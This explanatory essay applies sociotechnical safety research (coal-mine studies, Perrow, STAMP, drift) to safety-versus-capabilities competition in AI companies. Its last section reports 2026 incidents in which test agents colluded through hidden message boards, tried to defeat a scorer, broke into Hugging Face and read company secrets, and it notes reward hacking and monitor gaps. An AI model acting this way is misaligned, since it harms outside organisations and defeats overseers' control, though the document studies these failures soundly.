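# Sociotechnical risk and the competition between safety and capabilities work inside AI companies

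## What a sociotechnical system is, and what safety and capabilities work are

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations and technology whose behaviour depends on how they interact, so nobody can predict it from the people or the technology alone. Coal mines, hospitals and companies that build AI models are all sociotechnical systems. What an AI company's computers and models end up doing depends partly on who runs them, what those people earn bonuses for and who can tell them to stop. Some staff work on making the models more capable and others on making them safer, and the two groups compete for the same engineers, computers, time and decisions from senior management. The risk the company poses comes partly from its models and partly from how it settles this competition. The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from British coal mining in the late 1940s.

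### The coal-mine study

Britain had just nationalised its mines and needed plentiful, cheap coal to rebuild its industry. Eric Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity did not rise in step with mechanisation, that men were leaving for factory jobs and that absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. He came to the problem through Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there as a researcher.

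In the days of hand tools, a small team worked a short stretch of coal and did every part of the job. Longwall mining replaced the short stretches with one very long face and spread the work over three shifts. One shift cut under the coal and broke it up with explosives, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the last moved the conveyor forward for the following day. Each man now had one task, and supervisors coordinated the tasks instead of the team.

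Trist and Bamforth described the consequences in a 1951 article, "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a page about the article by the podcast Talking About Organizations, no person or team could see the whole task any more, morale suffered, and the men began fighting and blaming one another. The podcasters credit the longwall method with greater efficiency, whereas Trist wrote that productivity lagged behind the machinery. Both can be true, since a mine can produce more coal than before but less than its machines should allow.

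Bamforth also told Trist about an exception at his old pit, which Trist remembered being excited to hear about. In a new seam called the Haighmoor, better roof control had made short faces possible again, and the miners had used the chance to revive self-managing teams alongside modern equipment. They swapped roles and shifts with very little supervision. Absence and accidents were low, and output was high. The regional coal board nevertheless stopped the research and objected even to a mention of the seam in the 1951 article. Its managers said that self-managing groups might do well on short faces but could never run a long one. The seam's results couldn't rule this out, because the Haighmoor differed from ordinary pits in its layout as well as its teams.

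A later study in the Durham coalfield met that objection. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, management had divided the men into 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, the men formed a single team, rotated between tasks and shared one pay packet equally.

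| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38, in 14 groups | 41, in one group |
| Working time that went on side tasks and delays | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed, for all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of what the face could yield | 78% | 95% |
| Weeks before the team first missed a cut | 12 | 65 |

These figures reflect how the work was divided and paid for. Management paid the cutters on the conventional face by the yard, so they concentrated on yardage and didn't worry about leaving coal for the next group to dig out. The men who shovelled coal were paid by the ton and set their roof supports with little thought for whoever would have to remove them. Side tasks took 32 per cent of the time, and 25 of those 32 points were extra work that one group had made for another. Nobody objected much, because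 management paid for the extra work too. On the composite face, the men had to clear up any mess they made, so they made almost none.

The managers of the conventional pit had recommended that face to the researchers as typical and satisfactory. Over the years they had come to take its output as natural, and when Trist and colleagues first showed them the results, the managers did not believe the organisation of the team could be to blame.

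The raw tonnage overstates the composite face's advantage, because that face had a thicker layer of coal and better haulage. The percentages of potential output, which correct for both, show a smaller gap. The study compared only one pair of faces. The researchers claimed to have found the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size, and they expected the best conventional faces to beat the worst composite ones. The two faces also differed in both pay and how the men divided the work, so the study can't show which difference had the larger effect.

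### Joint optimisation

Trist concluded that designers should treat equipment and people as two halves of one design problem, because economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well the halves fit. Engineers had usually chosen the technology first and then designed whatever organisation it seemed to require. If people suffered as a result, managers tried to compensate afterwards with better pay or friendlier supervision. Researchers call Trist's approach joint optimisation, which *Humanizing work in the digital age* (Guest, Knox and Warhurst, 2022) explains as getting the best out of both systems instead of pursuing one at the expense of the other. The most powerful machine, with a crew arranged around it as an afterthought, may therefore do worse than a less powerful one with a crew and a pay scheme that suit it.

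Guest and colleagues openly acknowledge the many criticisms of the research tradition that grew from this. Some critics complained that the studies involved plenty of action but too little data. Others found the division into a "social" and a "technical" system artificial. In practice, projects often didn't change the two jointly. A 1982 review of 134 American experiments found that 53 per cent introduced self-managing groups and only 16 per cent changed the technology. The gains did not always last either. Of four Indian weaving mills that had adopted group working in the 1950s, one still had it intact in 1970, two had let it deteriorate and the fourth had lost it.

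There is also a historical objection to the story of machines breaking up teams. Allsop and Wray argue in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that British mining groups kept their autonomy through a series of new technologies and changes in pay, and lost it only when full automation arrived with surveillance systems that let managers see how they worked. If that is right, longwall machinery did less damage by itself than the 1951 account suggests. This is compatible with the central idea that the same equipment can give quite different results depending on how people choose to organise the work, and may even support it.

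### The parts of an AI company

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this way of thinking to AI. It uses "AI system" for the whole arrangement in use, including the model, the data pipelines, the people who set its objectives, the reviews it has to pass and the incentives of everyone involved. One of its examples is a program that American health services used to pick out patients who needed extra care. The program's developers used the past cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had been explicitly worried about bias. The fault lay in the relation between the cost data and the society that produced it, so an engineer who inspected only the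 code would have had trouble finding it.

In a company that builds large AI models, the technical parts include:

- the data from which models learn
- the training runs, in which clusters of specialised chips adjust a model over weeks or months
- the test environments, which are computers set apart so that staff can try a model out
- the monitoring tools that record what models and users do
- the products that customers use

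The social parts are the teams and how the company pays them, the deadlines, the contractors who supply data or carry out tests, the board that oversees the executives, and the investors whose money pays for the chips. A change in the social parts can alter how the technical parts work, and vice versa. For example, a bonus for shipping by June may determine how long a model spends in a test environment.

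### One model, from pre-training to release

Companies have different job titles and committees, but they do the work in broadly the same order, so an imaginary model can serve as an example.

Executives first decide how large the new model will be. This is mostly a decision about compute, the computing power that a company uses to train, test and run models. Compute is expensive enough that investors and the board take an interest. Meanwhile, a data team gathers text, code and images, some from outside suppliers.

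The next step is pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Research engineers choose the design and watch the run, and infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world and can continue a document from its opening, but it's not yet much use as an assistant.

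A different set of researchers then trains it to be one. They show it good answers, many of them written or rated by contractors, and put it through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The rewards come largely from tasks that a computer can score automatically. A typical task might give the model a faulty program and a set of checks that the repaired program must pass. The model tries many times, and each success strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Staff or outside firms write thousands of these tasks. This training helps turn the model into an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line.

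Alignment researchers, who study whether a model pursues what its developers intend, also work on the model at this stage. Their work is difficult because a score is only a proxy for what the developers intend, much as yards of cut coal were a proxy for a well-run coal face. An agent that passes the checks without repairing the program gets the same reward as one that repairs it.

Testers should examine the model next. Some measure what it can do, and others, known as red-teamers, attack it to find out how it can go wrong. Outside organisations may take part, and security staff are responsible for keeping an agent inside its test environment. The test findings go to a release gate, where a named person or body must give approval before work continues. Product managers usually have a release date in mind by then. If the model is approved, product engineers make it available to customers and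 monitoring staff watch for misuse and faults. What they learn feeds into the next model, which other colleagues have probably already started.

Each team in this sequence has to work with what the previous team left, as the Durham miners did. If the people writing reinforcement-learning tasks rush and leave a flaw in the scoring, the testers may receive a model that has learned to exploit it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Because the term is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model within months.

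### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to let AI systems do more things, or do them better or more cheaply. Examples include designing a larger pre-training run, writing new programming tasks for reinforcement learning, and rewriting the software that serves a model so that each answer needs less compute.

Safety work is research, testing, security and safeguards meant to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. It includes alignment research as well as more practical work. One team may test whether a model would give useful help to someone planning a biological attack. Another may build a monitor that halts an agent that tries to leave its test environment. A third may protect the finished model from thieves, who could run it without its safeguards.

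Some work is both safety and capabilities work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to produce abuse and much better at following instructions, which is what customers pay for. Similarly, a model that makes fewer false statements is safer for a doctor to rely on and a better product for the company to sell.

People disagree about where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. The definitions above classify work by its intended purpose, and a manager defending a budget can describe almost any improvement as intended for safety. Kroll and colleagues, who are sharp critics of the AI safety field, instead treat safety as a property of the whole system in use. They class alignment with efforts to make one component perform better, and they argue that many AI safety methods confuse safety with improved functionality, though they grant that good components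 are necessary.

Their warning is sound, since a model can score well on every safety test and still be controlled by a company that ignores its own alarms. But applied strictly, their distinction would count much alignment research as capabilities work. That seems wrong, because a capable agent that pursues something other than what its developers intended is dangerous in almost any organisation. Sorting work by its aim is still the more practical rule for counting people or chips, provided somebody also checks what the work achieved.

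### What the two compete for

Kroll and colleagues describe a pattern from older industries in which incentives draw effort towards functionality and away from safety, because people see safety activities as adding cost and delay. They give the example of Boeing, where business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner. The Boeing case doesn't show how strong this pull is in an AI company, but it suggests looking at the four things that safety and capabilities work both need and that the company cannot quickly get more of.

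*Staff* are scarce because few people know how to train and test large models. Many of their skills are useful for both safety and capabilities work. An engineer who can build an environment to catch an agent cheating can also build one to teach it to program.

*Compute* is scarce because a chip running a safety experiment can't be used to train the next model at the same time, and the company will have plans for all of its chips.

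*Calendar time* is short between the end of training and the launch. Thorough testing takes weeks, and a rival may release something in the meantime. A company with enough money can eventually hire more people and buy more chips, but some tests have to wait for the results of others, and extra staff won't shorten that wait by much.

Unlike the others, *authority to decide* can't be divided by the hour. Somebody must be able to halt a training run or hold back a release. If the head of testing wants another month and the head of product wants to launch on Tuesday, they may be able to compromise on the date, but one person still needs the power to impose it.

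## How sound parts combine into an accident

A head of testing and a head of product can reach a sensible compromise over a launch date and still leave their company with a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Neither has to make a mistake that a colleague would notice. Researchers have studied accidents that arise this way since the late 1970s, mostly in power stations, aircraft and spacecraft, and still disagree about how far an organisation can prevent them.

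### Normal accidents

In 1979 more than half the core of a nuclear reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a safety device that the plant had just installed. The operators could easily have handled any one failure alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made matters worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who had just arrived, about two hours in, hadn't worked out what was happening.

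The American sociologist Charles Perrow built what he called normal accident theory around this case. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies have two properties that make such accidents inevitable, however many warnings and safeguards their engineers build in.

One is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and staff either can't see the sequence of events or can't make sense of it in time. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex in this sense than an assembly line, where a fault halfway along won't combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

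The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly changes the others, the steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there is little spare time or material to absorb a problem. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer is away, a colleague can take the class.

A system with both properties can have what Perrow called a system accident. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and coupling spreads the damage before anybody understands it. Such an accident is "normal" because it follows from the way the system works, though it may be very rare. Perrow did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. He thought preventable accidents were far more common than system accidents.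 But he also pointed out that pressure to produce more makes small failures more frequent, so more of them can combine in a complex system.

This is a problem for anyone trying to make a system safer by adding to it, because every alarm, backup or filter is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which contained a piece of zirconium added purely as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

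A backup can also do harm by encouraging people to take more risks. Challenger's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings, with a second ring behind the first in case it failed. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the second ring helped convince managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first ring failed. When the first ring did fail, it caused the second to fail too.

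Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about backups but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They write that backups are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer, and that several better ways also make the system simpler. For example, a designer can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

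They also doubt that Perrow sorted industries correctly. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and airliners rarely crash. He rated mining low on both properties, but it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' coupling by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Complexity and coupling are probably more useful for comparing two designs for the same job than for predicting which industries will have disasters.

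### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, took the opposite approach and looked for organisations that did dangerous work with hardly any serious accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which they called high-reliability organisations. Roberts suggested that an organisation qualifies if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and didn't. Dulac and colleagues think almost any organisation would pass this test. One can imagine a dangerous activity going wrong at every second of the day, so even a firm with daily accidents might qualify.

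Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who joined the research, later worked with colleagues on a list of five habits that such organisations share:

- they worry constantly about failure
- they are reluctant to accept simple explanations
- they pay close attention to day-to-day operations
- they prepare to recover from trouble as well as to avoid it
- they defer to the people with the most relevant experience

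On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

That example also suggests why the habits may be hard to copy. The sailor only has authority to call the landing off, and a plane that climbs away over an empty sea is almost always safe. But at busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Giving someone the power to stop one process is safe only if they know what stopping it will do to the others, or if designers have kept the processes well apart.

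More broadly, Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley group studied unusually favourable cases. La Porte himself described people who knew almost everything technical about their work. Carriers had undergone only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. The researchers were aboard in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much, so safety competed with few other goals. Most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station, while managers went on describing safety as the top priority.

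### What the two theories predict for a software company

Neither theory began with software companies, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. Perrow's chart of industries places research and development firms near universities, as complex but loosely coupled. He might therefore have worried little about a small software company, whose engineers can postpone a release or withdraw a bad one.

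Growth could make the company more prone to accidents. If it builds all its products on one model, gives hundreds of teams the same login system and lets agents act at any hour without waiting for a person, a fault can spread faster than staff can discuss it. Perrow's theory would then predict occasional accidents that no single team could have foreseen, including some that the company's own safeguards helped to cause.

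The research on high-reliability organisations is more hopeful. If it is right, a company that investigates its near misses and lets junior engineers halt a launch should have fewer accidents than a competitor that does neither. But a fast-growing company lacks most of the conditions the aircraft carriers had. Its staff don't fully understand their newest models, the technology changes every few months, many employees are new, and a cancelled launch costs money. Leveson and colleagues consider the stability of the organisations first studied impractical for firms that have to compete on innovation.

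The software industry has one encouraging precedent. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline large internet companies use to keep their services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate. When a service has used up its budget, they postpone new features. Managers can usually overrule this, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review afterwards.

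So a company that changes quickly can adopt at least some of the habits. It has a financial incentive to do so, because outages drive away customers and reliability is therefore profitable in the long run. It has no such incentive to reduce a hazard that mostly harms outsiders. Perrow counted this "socialisation of risk", in which the harm falls on the public, among the reasons preventable accidents keep happening.

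### Leveson's control model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from constraints that a system must never break, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the parts of the system interact in a way that breaks a constraint, so an investigator asks who or what should have enforced it and why that didn't work.

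The basic unit of the model is a loop. A controller, which may be a person or software, takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a picture of the process, called a process model, which it uses to choose the next action. Managers are also controllers. They send down policies, standards and money, and receive status reports and incident reports. A company is a stack of these loops, perhaps with a regulator at the top and machines at the bottom.

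Trouble often starts in the process model, because a controller can act only on its picture of the process. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. Software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors briefly gave false signals, as such sensors normally do. The software's requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. But the software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. It registered a landing and turned off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

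The legs, sensors, engines and software had all worked as specified, so an engineer who tested each one separately would have passed them all.

Leveson and Thomas give another example from Washington State, where car ferries serve the islands. A car hire company fitted its vehicles with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the hire cars disabled themselves, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived to pull the cars ashore.

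*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (Thomas, 2013) sets out a method for finding hazards in advance, and its core is the four ways a control action can be unsafe. One action at an imaginary AI company, cutting the network connection of an agent being tested, can illustrate all four.

| How the action is unsafe | Imaginary example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when safety requires it | The agent is reaching computers outside its test environment and nobody cuts the connection |
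| Taking it creates a hazard | The cut also disconnects the monitoring tools, while a copy of the agent keeps running elsewhere |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff cut the connection after the agent has sent the files |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Staff restore the connection before anybody has closed the route the agent used |

The method, called STPA, has four steps. The analyst decides which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them, draws the control loops, checks every control action for the four problems, and asks how each problem could come about. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) lists things to check in the loop, including a wrong process model and missing or late feedback.

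In the first row of the table, nobody is careless and no equipment is broken. But the network logs may reach the head of testing some hours late. Her screen may show how many tasks the agent has completed but nothing about its network traffic, so she goes on believing that the test environment has no way out. Or she may assume that the security team is watching the network while the security team assumes that she is. Leveson and colleagues note that two decision-makers can each think the other is taking the necessary action.

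Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others did and many more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Kroll and colleagues recommend STPA for AI but leave open whether it works for models that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. They also warn that an analysis is valid only for the part of the world the analyst included, and that people may mistake a very detailed analysis for proof that the system is safe.

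Leveson's group used the approach to build a mathematical model of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In the simulation, trying to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo rushed work, and it made the design far less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both the schedule and the budget, which surprised NASA's managers. These results are simulated, but they suggest that a week of early safety work doesn't necessarily delay a launch by a week.

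### Drift

A control loop that works when it is designed may not work three years later. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically; beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will bear; and beyond the third, the work is no longer acceptably safe.

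Managers look for savings, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both changes also tend to move it towards the safety boundary, and unless something counteracts them, the work will eventually cross it. The safety boundary is also the hardest of the three to see. Monthly accounts show overspending and people know when they are exhausted, but a well-defended system can operate beyond the safety boundary for a long time without an accident.

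Rasmussen applied this thinking to the car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. As Leveson and colleagues tell it, each decision could be correct in its own narrow context, but nobody knew how the decisions would interact. By the end, if one small deviation hadn't sunk the ship, another would have.

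The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process in her 1996 study of the Challenger launch, in which all seven astronauts died. She called it the normalisation of deviance: an organisation comes to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing visibly bad has followed from it. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged O-rings in a way the design did not allow for, but the shuttles returned safely. Engineers studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and their judgement became the starting point for the next decision. When a few engineers warned against launching in the cold of January 1986, they were arguing against a record of successful flights. Kroll and colleagues add that pressures at both NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch.

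Perrow saw large, avoidable mistakes in the case, but Vaughan saw people who mostly followed their organisation's rules for handling risk. The number of exceptions NASA had granted makes her account more plausible. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem that nobody had fully resolved. The programme had a little over 4,000 components in its most critical categories. Any one waiver might have been sensible, and NASA could hardly have waited to understand everything before it flew.

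Steps towards danger usually look sensible to the people taking them. Imagine that an AI company's testers spent four weeks on the last model and found nothing serious in the fourth week, so they spend three on the next one. The model after that is only a small update, so they reuse some of the old results. A monitor produces forty false alarms a day, and an engineer makes it less sensitive so that colleagues will read the alarms that remain. Somebody opens a network connection for the afternoon so that an agent can download software for a test, but nobody is assigned to close it.

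Each of these people has a reason, perhaps a written one, and can truthfully say that there has been no trouble so far. They compare their step with last month's practice instead of the original rule. After a year or two, testing has halved without anyone proposing to halve it. Meanwhile, the evidence that the cuts are safe seems to improve, because every uneventful launch looks like proof that the previous cut did no harm.

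It is easy to attribute an accident to drift afterwards, when everybody knows which steps mattered. But some safety margins are excessive, and the fourth week of testing may have been a waste of time. The theory doesn't give staff a way to tell a harmless cut from a dangerous one. A company can write down the original limits and compare current practice with those limits instead of with the previous month's practice.

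### Six lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues apply much of this research to AI. They identify six "unlearned lessons", which are faults they see in the AI industry and that investigators have found in one disaster after another.

| Lesson | A past disaster | How it appears in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Operators and regulators discounted early incidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s | Staff treat benchmark scores as proof of safety and ignore how customers will use the model |
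| Incentives | Boeing assured regulators that a 737 MAX subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but pilots never learned of key differences | Targets reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner, and later lost it | Managers talk of a race, and trial versions become infrastructure that others depend on |
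| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test revealed its exposure to rising interest rates, and the bank changed the test's assumptions | Managers sideline research on harms or send the findings through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl's reactor exploded although, on this account, investigators found no failed component | Companies rely on filters and on certifying the model, and neglect the system around it |
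| "Kick the can" | An Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018 and the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist | A "human in the loop" takes the blame, and the company disclaims harm done by its customers |

The bank illustrates Leveson's loop. It received accurate feedback about its position, then changed its model of the process so that the danger no longer appeared in it. Rising interest rates caused the bank to fail about two and a half years later.

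The Uber case matters for any company that employs people to approve an agent's actions. Someone who watches a machine do nearly everything correctly tends to stop concentrating and lose track of the situation, and so may miss the one action that is wrong. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position who takes the blame for the system's failure.

Their article synthesises cases, most of which other people investigated. It doesn't establish how many AI companies have each fault or how much any fault adds to the risk. The entries about AI are mostly brief, general descriptions that aren't based on any company's records. For firmer support, the article cites surveys and interviews in which practitioners said that their organisations' structures and incentives hindered safety work.

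The choice of cases is also a problem, since they all ended badly. Perrow complained that investigators who find two conditions after an accident will blame both, though nobody inspects the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Many companies are always in a rush, and few of them have disasters. The Berkeley group made the opposite error by picking organisations for their good records. To find out how much rushing matters, a researcher would need accident records from both companies that rush and companies that don't.

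Some of the cases are also open to dispute. Perrow put Chernobyl among the accidents in which designers, managers and workers all made large mistakes, so it is a poor example for a lesson about sound components. The Mars lander would have been a better one. The navy never established why the *Scorpion* sank, so the shortened overhaul is only a possible cause. The six lessons are a good list of things to look for inside an AI company, but finding them there doesn't show how likely an accident is.

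### A risk formula with the organisation in it

Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of an accident by its severity and add up the results for all the accidents they can think of. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, begin with a more general version from 1981, which describes risk as a list:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here *s* is an accident scenario, *f* is its likelihood and *c* is the harm it could do. Neither version has a term for how well people, technology and organisation work together, so Flehmig and colleagues add one, which they call sociotechnical alignment, or STA:

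R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

"Alignment" here means that the people, the AI system and the organisation suit one another, not that a model pursues what its developers intend. STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, a value of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it. STA depends on how transparent the AI system is, how competent the operators are and how much they trust the system, and how good the organisation's safety culture and training are.

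*The Missing Variable* uses the example of a plant that supplies ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. A second design adds one component to monitor the AI and another to check its inputs. By the usual risk formula, these additions reduce risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions also complicate the operators' job, that operators may not understand the monitor, and that they may have no instructions for when the monitor and the AI disagree. The additions could therefore raise the overall risk, which is Perrow's argument about safeguards expressed as an equation.

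The hydrogen case contains no figures, so this example uses invented ones to show how the formula works. Suppose an AI company worries about two scenarios. An agent might damage another firm's computers, with a likelihood of 2 per cent a year and a cost of 10 million dollars. Thieves might steal a model, with a likelihood of 0.1 per cent and a cost of 300 million.

- Before any change, the expected loss is 0.02 × 10 million + 0.001 × 300 million = 500,000 dollars a year, with STA at 1.
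- The company then installs a monitor that halves the likelihood of the first scenario. The loss falls to 100,000 + 300,000 = 400,000 dollars.
- But the monitor is confusing and staff stop trusting their tools. If STA rises to 1.4, the loss becomes 1.4 × 400,000 = 560,000 dollars, which is more than before the company bought the monitor.

The calculation also exposes some weaknesses. A single multiplier raises the risk of theft by 40 per cent, although confusion about an agent monitor has little bearing on theft. Flehmig and colleagues write that their "×" stands for interaction, so they may not intend plain multiplication, but they give no other rule for combining the terms. They don't explain the upper limit of 2 either, and it's hard to see why even the worst-run organisation should only double its risk. The multiplier may also count the same thing twice, because a careful analyst would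 already have allowed for confused staff in the 2 per cent. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional equation can capture such factors indirectly, but they argue that analysts tend to neglect factors that have no symbol of their own.

Nobody can currently measure STA. Flehmig and colleagues propose combining numbers with expert judgement, but they haven't settled how to weigh the three ingredients, and concede that their example is not a formal validation. It is easy to score a company's training or safety culture with a questionnaire, but showing that a particular score multiplies accidents by 1.4 instead of 1.1 would take accident records from many similar organisations. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and all of them change from year to year.

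A manager could still use the formula in reverse, to find how high STA can go before the monitor stops being worth having. In the invented example the limit is 1.25, since 1.25 × 400,000 is the original 500,000. Nobody could tell whether the true figure was 1.2 or 1.3, but the people who have to work with the monitor could probably say whether it had made their job slightly harder or much harder. A company can ask them that before it switches the monitor on permanently.

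## What the 2026 agent incidents show about the companies that ran them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. It took OpenAI nine days from the start of the attack to discover that the agents were its own. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. The companies published a good deal about who noticed what and when, so these cases can help show whether ideas from the study of reactors and spacecraft apply to AI companies.

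### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test on its own research computers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The prototype did most of the damage. The agents were supposed to work separately, with no connection to the internet.

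OpenAI later invited three outside investigators: two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

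OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why 700 agents attacked a company. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they believed the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get past.

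Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, cut off the intruder on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI's staff had by then seen several signs of trouble.

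| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Days before they traced the attack |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | An alarm led on-call staff to the ExploitGym test and its message board; they advised that the test could continue | 23 |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | 15 |
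| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | 13 |
| 19 July | Another alarm led responders to the test again, and they began to shut it down | 1 |
| 20 July | Staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords, which Hugging Face recognised | 0 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. But the 27 June alarm may have given the on-call staff very little information, because ExploitGym has agents hack things and the people who run it expect alarms. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure.

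Even the last response was slow. The alarm on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI.

### The incident as a control problem

An analyst using STAMP, Leveson's control model, identifies who should have enforced each safety constraint and what they could see at the time. The constraint here was that agents under test must not touch anything outside the test. At least five groups at OpenAI had some part in enforcing it.

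| Controller | What it was meant to do | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff running the test | Stop agents that strayed from their task | A live monitor of the agents' reasoning, and a list of the impossible tasks |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Decide whether the alarm justified stopping the test | Probably the news that a team had seen agents online in May |
| Leaders of incident response, 5–7 July | Decide when testing could safely resume | The existence of the message board, and what the agents' communication meant |
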